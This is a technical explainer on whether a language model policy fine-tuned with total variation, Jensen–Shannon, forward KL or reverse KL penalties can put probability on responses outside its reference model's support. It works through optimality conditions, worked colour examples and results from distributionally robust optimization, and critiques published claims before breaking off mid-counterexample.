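# Can a language model policy leave its reference model's support under total variation, Jensen–Shannon or forward KL regularization?

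## Regularized fine-tuning and the support of a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting a trained language model so that people prefer its answers. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions, collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, train a second model to score answers in line with those judgments, and then train the language model to score well. They usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour drifts from where it started. Developers can measure this drift in many ways, and their choice determines whether training can make the model produce text that the starting model could not produce at all.

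Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, set out the pieces in the usual notation. The reference model, p, is the starting model, frozen for the whole of training. The policy, π, is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reward, r, is the learned score. Wang and colleagues fit it with the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which people prefer response a to response b with probability exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))). Only the difference between the two rewards matters there, so adding the same constant to every response's reward changes nothing. Fine-tuning then looks for the policy that maximizes

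E_π[r] − β · D_f(π‖p)

where E_π[r] is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy, D_f is a measure of difference from a family called the f-divergences, and β, the penalty coefficient, sets the weight of the difference against the reward. In training the objective averages over many prompts, but in the idealized problem the policy can answer each prompt independently, so it is enough to look at one.

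Regularized fine-tuning subtracts a penalty from the learned reward because that reward only approximates what people want, and optimizing it hard enough leads the model to outputs where the approximation is bad. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists the symptoms of this over-optimization: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but extremely wrong. He also reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy to the reference model, KL(π‖p), usually called reverse KL.

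### Support

The support of a distribution is the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. Suppose the prompt asks for a primary colour, and the reference model answers "red" half the time, "blue" half the time, and "yellow" never. Its support is {red, blue}. A policy that answers "red" with probability 0.4, "blue" with 0.4 and "yellow" with 0.2 has left that support because it sometimes answers "yellow". Support escape occurs when the policy that maximizes the objective above leaves the reference model's support.

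The mechanism is easiest to see when some strings have exactly zero probability, although real language models give nearly every string a tiny positive probability, which complicates the analysis.

### The full definition of an f-divergence

An f-divergence compares a policy π with a reference model p through the ratio t = π/p of the probabilities they give each response. It is the average of f(t) over the responses that the reference model can give, weighted by their probabilities under p, where f is a convex function on the positive numbers with f(1) = 0. A response with the same probability under both models has t = 1 and contributes zero.

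That recipe breaks down at "yellow", where p is zero and the ratio does not exist. The repair is to treat zero as a limit. Let the policy give a response probability a, and let the reference probability p shrink towards zero. The contribution p · f(a/p) equals a · f(t)/t with t = a/p, and t grows without bound as p shrinks. So the contribution tends to a times the limit of f(t)/t. This limit is the slope at infinity of f, written f′(∞), and the complete definition is

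D_f(π‖p) = Σ p · f(π/p), summed over responses with p > 0, + f′(∞) × (policy probability where p = 0)

with the understanding that the last term is zero when the policy puts nothing there, even if the slope is infinite. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, define f-divergences this way. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, give the same formula with one more piece split off: responses that the policy has dropped altogether contribute f(0) per unit of reference probability, where f(0) is the limit of f at zero.

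For reverse KL the extra term is infinite, because the generator is f(t) = t log t and f(t)/t = log t grows without bound. Any nonzero probability on "yellow" therefore makes the penalty infinite and the objective minus infinity. Lambert's closed-form solution also rules out leaving the support. The best policy under reverse KL is p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) up to a normalizing constant, so a response with p(y) = 0 stays at zero whatever its reward.

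Most machine-learning papers leave the extra term out. Wang and colleagues define D_f as just the reference average of f(π/p), as do Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*. Omitting the term does not affect the main results of either paper, because they assume that the reference model gives every valid response positive probability, which makes the term zero. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026), a paper on policy-gradient methods, does include the limit of f(t)/t, as a boundary convention. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) instead sets the divergence to infinity whenever the first distribution leaves the support of the second, which rules out escape for every choice of f. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of decision-making under uncertain probabilities, point out that this convention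 is more common but less general, and that it agrees with the full definition when the slope at infinity is infinite.

Dropping the term without an assumption that makes it vanish can make the divergence negative. In the colour example, the policy's ratio is 0.8 for both "red" and "blue", so averaging t log t over those two answers gives 0.8 × log 0.8, about −0.18. The penalty would then reward the policy for leaving the reference model's support.

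### Reading the slope as a price

The slopes of different divergences are comparable only after their generators are normalized. Sason and Verdú and Polyanskiy and Wu note that adding c(t − 1) to f, for any constant c, leaves the divergence between two distributions unchanged, but it changes the slope at infinity by c. For example, Wang and colleagues list the generator of forward KL, KL(p‖π), as −log t. Its slope at infinity is zero, which would suggest that the policy incurs no penalty for putting probability on text outside the reference model's support. The generator t − 1 − log t defines the same divergence but has slope 1.

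Both versions give the colour policy a forward KL of 0.223. With −log t, all of it comes from the probability that "red" and "blue" have lost. With t − 1 − log t, that loss contributes only 0.023, and the 0.2 probability on "yellow" contributes the other 0.2. The usual convention is to choose c so that f′(1) = 0. Removing a little probability from the reference responses then adds nothing to the divergence to first order, and each unit of probability placed outside the support adds the slope at infinity. The table follows this convention and uses natural logarithms.

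| Divergence | f(t), with t = π/p | f(0) | Slope at infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖p) | t log t − t + 1 | 1 | ∞ |
| Forward KL, KL(p‖π) | t − 1 − log t | ∞ | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon (f-DPO form) | t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2) | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Total variation | ½ \|t − 1\| | ½ | ½ |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 1 | ∞ |

Kuhn and colleagues give the same slopes for the two KL divergences, total variation and chi-squared.

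Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Its f has a corner at t = 1, so it has no derivative there, but zero is one of its subgradients (the slopes of lines that touch the graph at the corner and never go above it), which satisfies the convention. Because of the corner, taking probability from the reference responses now increases the divergence to first order, by ½ per unit, which the table doesn't show. For the colour policy, the probability taken from "red" and "blue" adds 0.1 to the divergence, and the probability put on "yellow" adds another 0.1. Moving a unit of probability outside the support therefore adds 1 in total, twice the slope.

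The values in the Jensen–Shannon row also depend on how the divergence is scaled. It compares each distribution with the equal mixture of the two, and the standard version, used for example in *On f-Divergences* (2018), weights each comparison by one half. Wang and colleagues omit the halves in f-DPO, their extension of Direct Preference Optimization (a technique that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model), as does Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook. The unhalved divergence is twice the standard one, which has slope ½ log 2, about 0.35. The choice only changes the scale, since halving the divergence has the same effect as halving β, but a reward threshold worked out for one version is off by a factor of two for the other. Similarly, Sason and Verdú define total variation without the ½, which doubles every entry in its row.

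f-DPO also covers a family that fills the gap between the two KL rows. For α between 0 and 1, the α-divergence in Wang and colleagues' list has a derivative of (1 − t^(−α))/α, which approaches 1/α as t grows. Its slope at infinity is therefore 2 at α = ½ and 10 at α = 0.1. At α = 1 the family arrives at forward KL, with slope 1, and as α falls to 0 the price of unseen text rises without limit towards that of reverse KL.

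### The two directions of KL, and why boundedness is the wrong test

Forward KL is reverse KL with the arguments swapped. Lambert describes reverse KL as large when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference model puts little, and forward KL as large when the new model fails to cover outputs that are likely under the reference model. In the colour example, a policy that always answers "red" has a reverse KL of log 2, about 0.69, and an infinite forward KL, because it has dropped "blue". The policy that adds "yellow" has an infinite reverse KL and a forward KL of 0.223.

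The names are not universal. Kuhn and colleagues call KL(p‖π) the likelihood divergence and describe it as the "reverse" KL, the opposite of RLHF usage. Chi-squared also has two directions. Pearson's, which is the one in the table, has an infinite slope, while Neyman's, which swaps the arguments, has a slope of 1. Swapping the arguments of any f-divergence exchanges the last two columns of the table, so a result about "chi-squared regularization" is ambiguous unless the author gives the order of the arguments.

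A policy can leave its reference model's support under total variation, Jensen–Shannon or forward KL regularization, because these penalties can stay finite when the policy gives probability to a response outside that support. Reverse KL and chi-squared become infinite in that case, so they keep the policy within the support. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon are bounded, while reverse KL and chi-squared are unbounded, but forward KL shows that an unbounded penalty doesn't always keep the policy within the support. It becomes infinite if the policy drops a single reference response, yet adding a response from outside the support incurs only a finite penalty.

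The mistake comes from confusing the roles of f(0) and the slope f′(∞). Polyanskiy and Wu show that the divergence equals f(0) + f′(∞) when the policy and the reference model have no response in common. No pair of distributions can exceed that sum, because a convex f never rises above the line f(0) + t · f′(∞). The divergence is therefore bounded only if both numbers are finite, as they are for total variation (a maximum of 1) and for the unhalved Jensen–Shannon divergence (2 log 2, about 1.39). Whether a policy can leave the reference support depends only on the slope. Kuhn and colleagues show that, for distributions within a fixed divergence of the reference, an infinite slope keeps them inside the reference support and an infinite f(0) forces them to cover all of it. Forward KL has an infinite f(0) but a finite slope. Jeffreys' divergence, the sum of the two directions of KL, has an infinite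 value for both, so a policy under that penalty must have exactly the same support as the reference.

### A running example

In the smallest case that distinguishes these penalties, β = 1, every response in the reference support has reward 0, and a single response with reference probability zero has reward R. In the colour example, R is the score of "yellow".

The zero rewards involve no loss of generality, because only differences between rewards matter. The same is true of setting β = 1, because dividing the whole objective by β changes a reward of R to R/β without changing the best policy. R can be any number. A learned reward assigns a score to any text, including text that the reference model would never write.

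Let ε be the probability that the policy gives to the unseen response. It has to take that probability from the reference responses, and because f is convex and they all have the same reward, no way of taking it is cheaper than scaling every one of them down by the same factor, 1 − ε. The choice of a whole distribution then shrinks to the choice of one number between 0 and 1, the ε that maximizes

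ε · R − f(1 − ε) − ε · f′(∞)

A policy that stays at the reference model has ε = 0 and a value of 0. Under reverse KL or chi-squared regularization, every ε above 0 gives a value of minus infinity, however large R is. Under forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation, every ε strictly between 0 and 1 gives a finite value that increases with R, so whether the best policy leaves the reference model's support depends on R.

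## The view that a finite penalty lets the policy leave the support

Under a penalty with a finite slope at infinity, f′(∞), the best policy leaves the reference model's support once some response outside it has a high enough reward. Putting a unit of probability on an outside response with reward R adds R to the expected reward and β · f′(∞) to the penalty. Putting that unit on responses inside the support adds their reward to the expected reward, along with whatever it adds to the penalty there. The policy should leave the support when the outside response increases expected reward minus penalty by more, and convex optimization turns this comparison into an exact condition.

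### The conditions for an optimal policy

Take a single prompt and a finite list of possible responses. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length always has a finite list, though an enormous one. Written out in full, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) f(π(y)/p(y)) − β f′(∞) Σ π(y)

where the first sum runs over all responses, the second over those with p(y) > 0 and the third over those with p(y) = 0. The policy's probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1.

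The marginal value of a response is the rate at which J rises as the policy gives that response more probability. At the best policy, all responses with positive probability have the same marginal value, λ. If two of them differed, shifting a little probability from the lower to the higher would increase J. A response with zero probability can't have a marginal value above λ, because then shifting a little probability to it would increase J. λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1.

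For a response in the reference support, the derivative of p · f(π/p) with respect to π is f′(π/p), so the condition is

r(y) − β f′(π(y)/p(y)) = λ wherever π(y) > 0

with "≤ λ" in place of "= λ" if the policy has dropped the response. For a response outside the support, the penalty grows at the constant rate β f′(∞), so the condition is

r(y) − β f′(∞) ≤ λ, with equality wherever π(y) > 0

For a convex f, f(t)/t and the derivative f′(t) have the same limit as t → ∞. The condition outside the support is therefore the condition inside it with an infinite probability ratio, which is why the limit is written f′(∞).

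Any policy that satisfies these conditions is optimal. Let π satisfy them and let σ be any other policy. Because J is concave, J(σ) − J(π) is at most the sum, over all responses y, of the marginal value at π times the change σ(y) − π(y). The marginal value is λ wherever π(y) > 0. Where π(y) = 0, it is at most λ and the change can't be negative. The sum is therefore at most λ times the total change in probability, which is zero because both policies add up to 1, so J(σ) ≤ J(π).

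If f has a corner, as it does at t = 1 for total variation, the proof still works with any subgradient in place of f′ at that point.

### When the policy escapes

Start from the best policy among those that stay inside the reference support. Let V(m) be the most that the reference responses can contribute to J when they share a total probability of m. Let R be the highest reward of any unseen response. A policy that puts probability ε outside the support can then achieve

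V(1 − ε) + ε · (R − β f′(∞))

and no more, because the penalty outside the support is the same for every response and the one with reward R earns the most.

V is concave because J is. The expression is therefore concave in ε, and its maximum lies above ε = 0 exactly when it is rising at ε = 0. It rises there if R − β f′(∞) is greater than the rate at which V falls as probability starts to leave the reference responses. That rate is the largest λ that satisfies the conditions inside the support at the restricted optimum. So support escape occurs exactly when

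R − β · f′(∞) > λ_max

If the two sides are equal, staying inside the support is still optimal, although other policies may do equally well. If the slope is infinite, the left side is minus infinity, so the policy never leaves the support.

If f is differentiable, only one λ satisfies the conditions, so the word "largest" is redundant. If f has a corner, a range of values can satisfy them. The largest λ is the value lost by taking a little probability away from the reference responses, and the smallest is the value gained by adding a little. Leaving the support means taking probability away from those responses, so the largest λ is the relevant one.

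The condition doesn't depend on how f is normalized, because adding c(t − 1) to f lowers both sides of the inequality by βc. Both generators of forward KL therefore give the same threshold.

For the policy to give an unseen response any probability, that response must also have a higher reward than every response in the reference support, whichever divergence the developers choose. The slope of a convex function never exceeds its slope at infinity, so λ is at least r(y) − β f′(∞) for every reference response y. The inequality above can therefore hold only if R is greater than all of those rewards. If a reference response is at least as good as the unseen one, moving extra probability to it never adds a larger penalty. If f is differentiable and normalized so that f′(1) = 0, the policy always leaves the support once R exceeds the best reference reward by more than β f′(∞). This is because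 at least one reference response keeps or increases its probability at the restricted optimum, so f′ is not negative there and λ can't exceed that response's reward.

### Popping and suppressing

Researchers in distributionally robust optimization, a field of operations research, worked this out years before Wang and colleagues brought a range of f-divergences to preference training. They study decisions made under a probability distribution that the planner doesn't fully trust. The planner has a nominal distribution over scenarios, usually estimated from data, and looks for the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution close enough to the nominal one. Finding that worst distribution is mathematically the same task as regularized fine-tuning. The loss in a scenario corresponds to the reward of a response, the nominal distribution to the reference model, and the worst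 distribution to the policy.

Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, say that a scenario "pops" if it has zero probability under the nominal distribution but positive probability under the worst-case distribution. They call the reverse "suppressing". Popping requires a finite slope at infinity, which is the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. Suppressing requires a finite f(0), which is the limit of f(t) as t falls to zero. These two tests sort all f-divergences into four classes.

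| | Can suppress (f(0) finite) | Cannot suppress (f(0) infinite) |
|---|---|---|
| **Can pop (slope finite)** | Total variation, Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon | Forward KL, Neyman's chi-squared |
| **Cannot pop (slope infinite)** | Reverse KL, Pearson's chi-squared | Jeffreys' divergence |

The table translates Love and Bayraksan's names for the divergences into the ones used for fine-tuning. They call forward KL "Burg entropy", Pearson's chi-squared "modified χ²-distance" and Jeffreys' divergence "J-divergence". The Hellinger distance adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. Jensen–Shannon is not among their examples, but it belongs in the top left because its f(0) and slope are both finite. They also note that a symmetric divergence must allow both or neither.

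The classification was a response to Ben-Tal and colleagues, who in 2013 had posed the open problem of how the various divergences compare in practice. A later version of the paper, *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs for Data-Driven Optimization* (2016), keeps the classification and applies it to divergences that lead to common models of risk. Surveys credit it to the same two researchers. One survey, Rahimian and Mehrotra's *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019), also repeats the two cases most relevant here: variation distance can both suppress and pop scenarios, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the worst distribution to the nominal one, the counterpart of reverse KL, can only suppress them.

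Even when a divergence allows popping, a given scenario may not pop. Whether it does depends on a threshold in Love and Bayraksan's dual problem (an equivalent minimization over multipliers). The dual requires (h − μ)/λ to be at most the limit of f(t)/t for every scenario, where h is the scenario's cost, μ is the multiplier for total probability and λ is the multiplier for the divergence. With their μ written as λ and their λ as β, this is the condition r − β f′(∞) ≤ λ from above. They add that the dual is accurate even when some scenarios have zero nominal probability.

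Kuhn and colleagues prove a version that allows infinitely many possible outcomes, provided that the nominal distribution is discrete. They use a single variable, p₀, for the total probability placed outside the nominal support. They explain that one variable is enough because the divergence depends on how much probability leaves the support and not on where it goes, so all of it goes to an outcome with the greatest loss. Each unit of p₀ uses up f′(∞) of the permitted divergence and incurs that loss.

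A language model policy that leaves the support therefore puts all its escaped probability on the highest-reward outputs there. Suppose the reward model scores "yellow" at 2 and "green" at 1.9, and the reference model assigns both zero probability. If the policy leaves the support, all the escaped probability goes to "yellow" and "green" stays at zero. If both scored 2, every split between them would give the same objective value. Inside the support, under forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, each output's probability is proportional to its reference probability and increases smoothly with its reward.

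Kuhn and colleagues also report that much of the literature uses a restricted problem, introduced by Ben-Tal and colleagues, that admits only distributions inside the nominal support, even if the slope is finite. In their reduced problem, this restriction is the extra constraint p₀ = 0. The constraint would be redundant if a finite divergence already kept all probability inside the support, which counts against the claim that no f-divergence allows probability outside it.

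The theorems are better developed than the applications. Park and Bayraksan (2020), in *A Multistage Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Water Allocation under Climate Uncertainty*, planned the water supply of a growing part of Tucson, Arizona, with four divergences, two of which allow popping. They note that their model could include scenarios with zero nominal probability, but they don't use any. Jin, Laeven and den Hertog (2025), in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities*, define the divergence with the extra term but then assume that every nominal probability is positive, so no outcome can pop. The case for escape therefore rests on a proof short enough to check on the colour example.

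### Forward KL

In the running example, "red" and "blue" have reward 0 and the unseen "yellow" has reward R. The formulas below are written for general β, and the numerical values are for β = 1.

For forward KL, the generator −log t is the most convenient. Its derivative is −1/t, so the condition inside the support is r + βp/π = λ, and the optimal policy is

π(y) = βp(y) / (λ − r(y))

The slope at infinity of this generator is zero, so the condition for unseen responses is R ≤ λ. If the policy stays inside the support, the probabilities of "red" and "blue" must add up to 1, which gives λ = β. This satisfies the condition as long as R ≤ β. Once R exceeds β, the multiplier λ has to rise to R. The probabilities of "red" and "blue" then add up to β/R, and the remaining 1 − β/R goes to "yellow".

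A direct calculation gives the same answer. Giving "yellow" probability ε and scaling "red" and "blue" down by a factor of 1 − ε produces a forward KL of −log(1 − ε). The objective is then εR + β log(1 − ε), whose derivative R − β/(1 − ε) is zero at ε = 1 − β/R. With β = 1 and R = 2, the best policy answers "yellow" half the time and "red" and "blue" a quarter of the time each. With β = 1 and R = 1.25, the best policy is the one from the earlier example, with 0.4 on "red", 0.4 on "blue" and 0.2 on "yellow".

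### Jensen–Shannon

The generator in the f-DPO form has the derivative log(2t/(t + 1)), which is 0 at t = 1 and approaches log 2 as t grows. Solving the condition inside the support for the ratio t = π/p gives

π(y) = p(y) / (2e^((λ − r(y))/β) − 1)

If the policy stays within the reference model's support, λ = 0 and π = p. "Yellow" gets no probability when R − β log 2 ≤ λ, so the policy stays as long as R is at most β log 2, about 0.69β. Above that threshold, λ = R − β log 2. Substituting this into the formula gives each reference response probability p(y)/(e^(R/β) − 1), which leaves 1 − 1/(e^(R/β) − 1) outside the support.

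At R = 2, "yellow" has probability 0.84 and the two reference answers have about 0.08 each. For the standard, halved version of the divergence, replace β with β/2 in these formulas.

### Total variation

Scaling the probabilities of "red" and "blue" by 1 − ε gives a total variation of ε. The objective is ε(R − β), which is linear in ε, so the best ε is 0 if R < β and 1 if R > β. If R = β, every ε is equally good.

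The general condition gives the same threshold only because it uses the largest possible multiplier λ. The generator ½|t − 1| can have any slope from −½ to ½ at t = 1, so λ can be anything from −β/2 to β/2 when the policy equals the reference model. The largest value gives R − β/2 > β/2, or R > β. Setting λ to 0, as for a smooth divergence, would give a threshold of β/2, which is half the correct value.

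### Reverse KL

Reverse KL has an infinite slope, so "yellow" never receives any probability, and the best policy in the example equals the reference model for every finite R. Latham and Moharrami (2026) note in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that if some reference probabilities are zero, their optimization can be restricted to the reference support, and their guarantees do not cover the excluded responses.

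### Why the amounts differ

The table shows the probability that the best policy gives to "yellow" when β = 1.

| R | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon (f-DPO form) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99995 | 1 |

The slope at infinity, f′(∞), determines where each column starts to rise, except that total variation's corner adds an extra penalty. How fast the column rises after that depends on the penalty for taking probability away from the reference responses. When a fraction t of their original probability is left, moving more to "yellow" raises the penalty by β(f′(∞) − f′(t)) per unit, and the policy keeps moving probability until this rate reaches R.

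Under forward KL, the marginal penalty is β/t. It starts at β and rises to 2β when half the reference probability is left and 100β when a hundredth is left. It goes to infinity as t approaches zero, because forward KL grows without bound as the policy drops a response that the reference model gives. "Yellow" needs a reward of 100 to reach a probability of 0.99.

Under Jensen–Shannon, the penalty per unit of probability moved is β log(1 + 1/t). It also goes to infinity as t goes to 0, but only logarithmically, and it is just 4.6β when a hundredth of the reference probability is left. A reward of 4.6 is therefore enough to take "yellow" to 0.99. Under total variation, the penalty per unit is always β, so a reward large enough to move any probability is large enough to move all of it.

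*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports a related result for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It groups responses into strategies, which are sets of responses that training tends to reinforce together. Under a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty, the best distribution over strategies gives nearly all the probability to a single strategy if the gap between the best and second-best reward, divided by β, exceeds some finite threshold. The theorem assumes that the reference distribution gives every strategy positive probability. In the colour example, Jensen–Shannon produces the same concentration on a response that has zero reference probability, while reverse KL leaves that response at zero however large the gap is.

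The values in the Jensen–Shannon column never reach 1, even though the divergence belongs to the class that can suppress. A finite f(0) allows a policy to drop a response, but it doesn't mean that the best policy ever does. For Jensen–Shannon, f′(t) goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero, so the best policy keeps some probability on every reference response while β is positive. Park and Bayraksan describe a similar divide in the planning problem. Modified chi-squared, whose generator has a finite slope at zero, can suppress any scenario individually. The counterpart of reverse KL and the Hellinger distance, whose slopes there are infinite, suppress either nothing or everything except the most costly scenarios. Total variation's slope at zero is also finite, so it can give "red" and "blue" zero probability.

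The α-divergences in f-DPO show that a policy with a higher threshold for leaving the support can eventually put more probability outside it. The penalty for moving the next unit of probability is β/(α t^α), so the threshold in the running example is β/α. At α = ½, "yellow" gets no probability until R = 2, but at R = 10 it has a probability of 0.96, more than under forward KL. At α = 0.1, it gets none until R = 10, but its probability then rises abruptly and reaches 99.9% by R = 20, against 95% under forward KL. As α falls towards zero and the divergence approaches reverse KL, the policy leaves the support later and more suddenly.

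### Unequal rewards

Real responses don't all score the same, and the thresholds change when they differ. Once the policy has escaped, the multiplier equals R − β f′(∞), whatever the other rewards are. Each reference response then keeps a probability that depends only on its own reference probability and on how far its reward falls short of R:

- under forward KL, π(y) = βp(y) / (R − r(y))
- under Jensen–Shannon, π(y) = p(y) / (e^((R − r(y))/β) − 1)

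If R is higher than every reference reward, the policy leaves the reference model's support exactly when these probabilities add up to less than 1, and it places the remaining probability outside the support. The two formulas give nearly the same value for a response when the gap between its reward and R is small compared with β, because e^x − 1 is close to x when x is small.

Let M be the highest reward of any response, seen or unseen. Under total variation, a reference response whose reward is within β of M keeps its reference probability, or gains some if it is the best response. A reference response whose reward is more than β below M loses all its probability to the best response. The policy therefore leaves the support when R is higher than the best reference reward and more than β above the worst one.

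Suppose "red" now has a reward of 0.5 and "blue" still has 0, with β = 1. The table gives the best policy at two values of R, with probabilities in the order red, blue, yellow.

| Penalty | Escape begins at R = | Policy at R = 1.2 | Policy at R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | never | 0.62, 0.38, 0 | 0.62, 0.38, 0 |
| Forward KL | 1.31 | 0.62, 0.38, 0 | 0.33, 0.25, 0.42 |
| Jensen–Shannon (f-DPO form) | 1.03 | 0.49, 0.22, 0.29 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.78 |
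| Total variation | 1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 |

The higher reward for "red" raises the thresholds for forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, because probability inside the support now yields more reward. Total variation's threshold stays at 1 because the first probability to leave comes from "blue". Jensen–Shannon had the lowest threshold when the rewards were equal, but total variation has the lowest here, so we can't use the slopes alone to rank how readily these penalties let the policy leave the support. Under total variation, the probability now moves in two steps instead of all at once. The probability of "blue" moves to "yellow" when R passes 1, and that of "red" follows when R passes 1.5. With many reference responses at different rewards, it would move in many small steps.

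### A cap instead of a penalty

These thresholds all apply to the penalty form, which subtracts β times the divergence from the reward. Most of the literature on robust planning uses the constraint form, which limits the divergence to a fixed budget. Jin and colleagues state that solving their planning problem under the constraint is equivalent to solving it with a penalty of one specific weight. The same optimality conditions therefore apply, but β is now the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, so its value is determined by the budget and the rewards rather than chosen directly.

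With a budget instead of a penalty, any positive reward R for "yellow" is enough to make the policy leave the support in the original example, where "red" and "blue" both have reward 0. Moving probability to "yellow" is the only way to gain reward, so the policy does it until the budget runs out. A forward KL budget of 0.223 gives "yellow" a probability of 0.2 whether R is 0.01 or 1,000, and so does a total variation budget of 0.2.

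Rahimian and Mehrotra give the general solution for a total variation budget δ between 0 and 1, which they attribute to several earlier papers. The worst distribution moves a total probability of δ from the outcomes with the lowest values to the outcome with the highest value, even if that outcome has no nominal probability. So if "red" has reward 0.5, "blue" 0 and "yellow" 0.6, a budget of 0.2 moves 0.2 from "blue" to "yellow". In the penalty form with β = 1, "yellow" would need a reward above 1 to receive any probability.

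Under a small forward KL or Jensen–Shannon budget, the optimal policy doesn't always leave the support. A slight shift of probability from "blue" to "red" increases these divergences in proportion to the square of the amount moved, while a slight shift to "yellow" increases them in direct proportion. When the budget is tiny, the shift inside the support therefore gives more reward for the same divergence. With rewards of 0.5 for "red", 0 for "blue" and 2 for "yellow", the optimal policy only makes "red" more likely until the forward KL budget exceeds about 0.01, and then it also gives "yellow" some probability.

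## The view that f-divergence regularization always preserves the support

Since 2023 the information theorists Francisco Daunas, Iñaki Esnaola, Samir Perlaza and Vincent Poor have argued that a regularized solution has exactly the support of its reference, whichever f-divergence the penalty uses. They work on empirical risk minimization, the standard setup of statistical learning, in which a learner looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training data. That average error is the model's empirical risk. In their version the learner chooses a probability distribution over models and minimizes

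average risk + β · D_f(π‖p)

This becomes the fine-tuning problem of the previous sections, written as a minimization, when responses replace models and negative reward replaces risk. They call reverse KL "Type-I" regularization and forward KL "Type-II". They also swap the symbols used above, writing λ for the penalty coefficient and β for the multiplier. The formulas below keep the earlier notation.

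In their papers on general f-divergences, they search only among distributions inside the reference support, so the solution can't be anywhere else. In their papers on forward KL, they allow distributions that reach outside the support but claim that the best one never does. The forward KL claim is false as stated, as a case with three responses shows.

### Searching only inside the support

A distribution π is absolutely continuous with respect to p if π gives zero probability to every event that has zero probability under p. For a list of responses, this means the support of π lies within the support of p. *Equivalence of Empirical Risk Minimization to Regularization on the Family of f-Divergences* (Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues, 2024) and *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues, 2026) both define the divergence only for distributions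 π that meet this condition, and minimize only over them.

Within that set they prove a general formula. Suppose that f is strictly convex and differentiable, and let g be the inverse of its derivative. If some λ makes the following probabilities positive and makes them add up to 1, they are the best policy:

π(y) = p(y) · g(−(λ + risk(y))/β)

The policy then gives positive probability to every response in the reference model's support. Daunas and colleagues conclude that this support creates a bias that no training data can overcome, "regardless of the choice of f-divergence". They also show that the same policy solves the constrained problem when the divergence budget equals the policy's own divergence from the reference.

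The theorem proves that the policy keeps every response in the reference model's support, but assumes that it adds none from outside. This assumption doesn't affect the result for reverse KL, chi-squared and Jeffreys' divergence, because their infinite slopes would keep the policy inside the support anyway. It does affect whether the policy can leave the support under forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger, which are also among the 2024 paper's worked examples.

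Suppose "red" has risk 1, "blue" has risk 2 and the unseen "yellow" has risk 0, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that answers "red" and "blue" half the time each. Under Jensen–Shannon in the f-DPO form, the best policy inside the support has an expected risk plus penalty of about 1.04. A policy that always answers "yellow" has zero risk and the maximum penalty, 0.1 × 2 log 2, for a total of about 0.14. This policy isn't absolutely continuous with respect to the reference model, so the search excludes it.

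One can defend the restriction by using the common convention that the divergence is infinite outside the reference support. The result is then correct, but it doesn't show how the divergences differ.

The claim that the best policy drops no answers also has limits. With the same risks and chi-squared as the penalty, the formula would give "blue" a probability of −0.75. No valid λ exists, so the theorem doesn't apply. The best policy inside the support drops "blue" and always answers "red". This happens whenever β is 0.25 or less. Daunas and colleagues warn that their solution may need a minimum coefficient under chi-squared, Jensen–Shannon and forward KL. The theorem doesn't cover total variation, because its f has a corner and is straight on either side.

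### The claim about forward KL

Under forward KL, every candidate must cover the reference support but may also put probability elsewhere. Reverse KL rules out models that extend beyond the reference support, however well they fit the data. Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2023) introduced the forward KL problem in *Analysis of the Relative Entropy Asymmetry in the Regularization of Empirical Risk Minimization* because it seemed to avoid this restriction, but they concluded that it does not.

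Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry of the Relative Entropy in the Regularization of Empirical Risk Minimization*, give the fuller treatment. Their solution is the earlier forward KL formula with reward written as negative risk,

π(y) = β p(y) / (λ + risk(y))

for reference responses, with λ chosen so that these probabilities add up to 1. Nothing is left for any other response. Everything rests on their Lemma 3, according to which the lowest cost over all candidates is no lower than the lowest cost over candidates with exactly the reference support.

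The lemma has some intuitive appeal. Placing probability outside the support does nothing to reduce forward KL, and that probability has to be taken from responses within the support, which raises the penalty. The 2023 paper explains the lemma in these terms, stating that the penalty for considering outside models is always greater than the reduction in risk from including them.

Daunas and colleagues also argue from an equivalence. They prove that the forward KL solution above solves a reverse KL problem with coefficient 1 and with log(λ + risk(y)) in place of the risk. A reverse KL policy can't leave the reference support. If every forward KL problem can be rewritten this way, it seems that a forward KL policy can't either, and they present this limitation as a consequence of the equivalence.

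### A counterexample with three responses

The colour example with risks 1, 2 and 0 and β = 0.1 contradicts the lemma. This example is an independent check that does not appear in any of the papers, and readers can redo its arithmetic by hand.

Inside the support, λ must satisfy 0.05/(λ + 1) + 0.05/(λ + 2) = 1, so λ ≈ −0.9475. The table compares the resulting policy with one that mostly answers "yellow".

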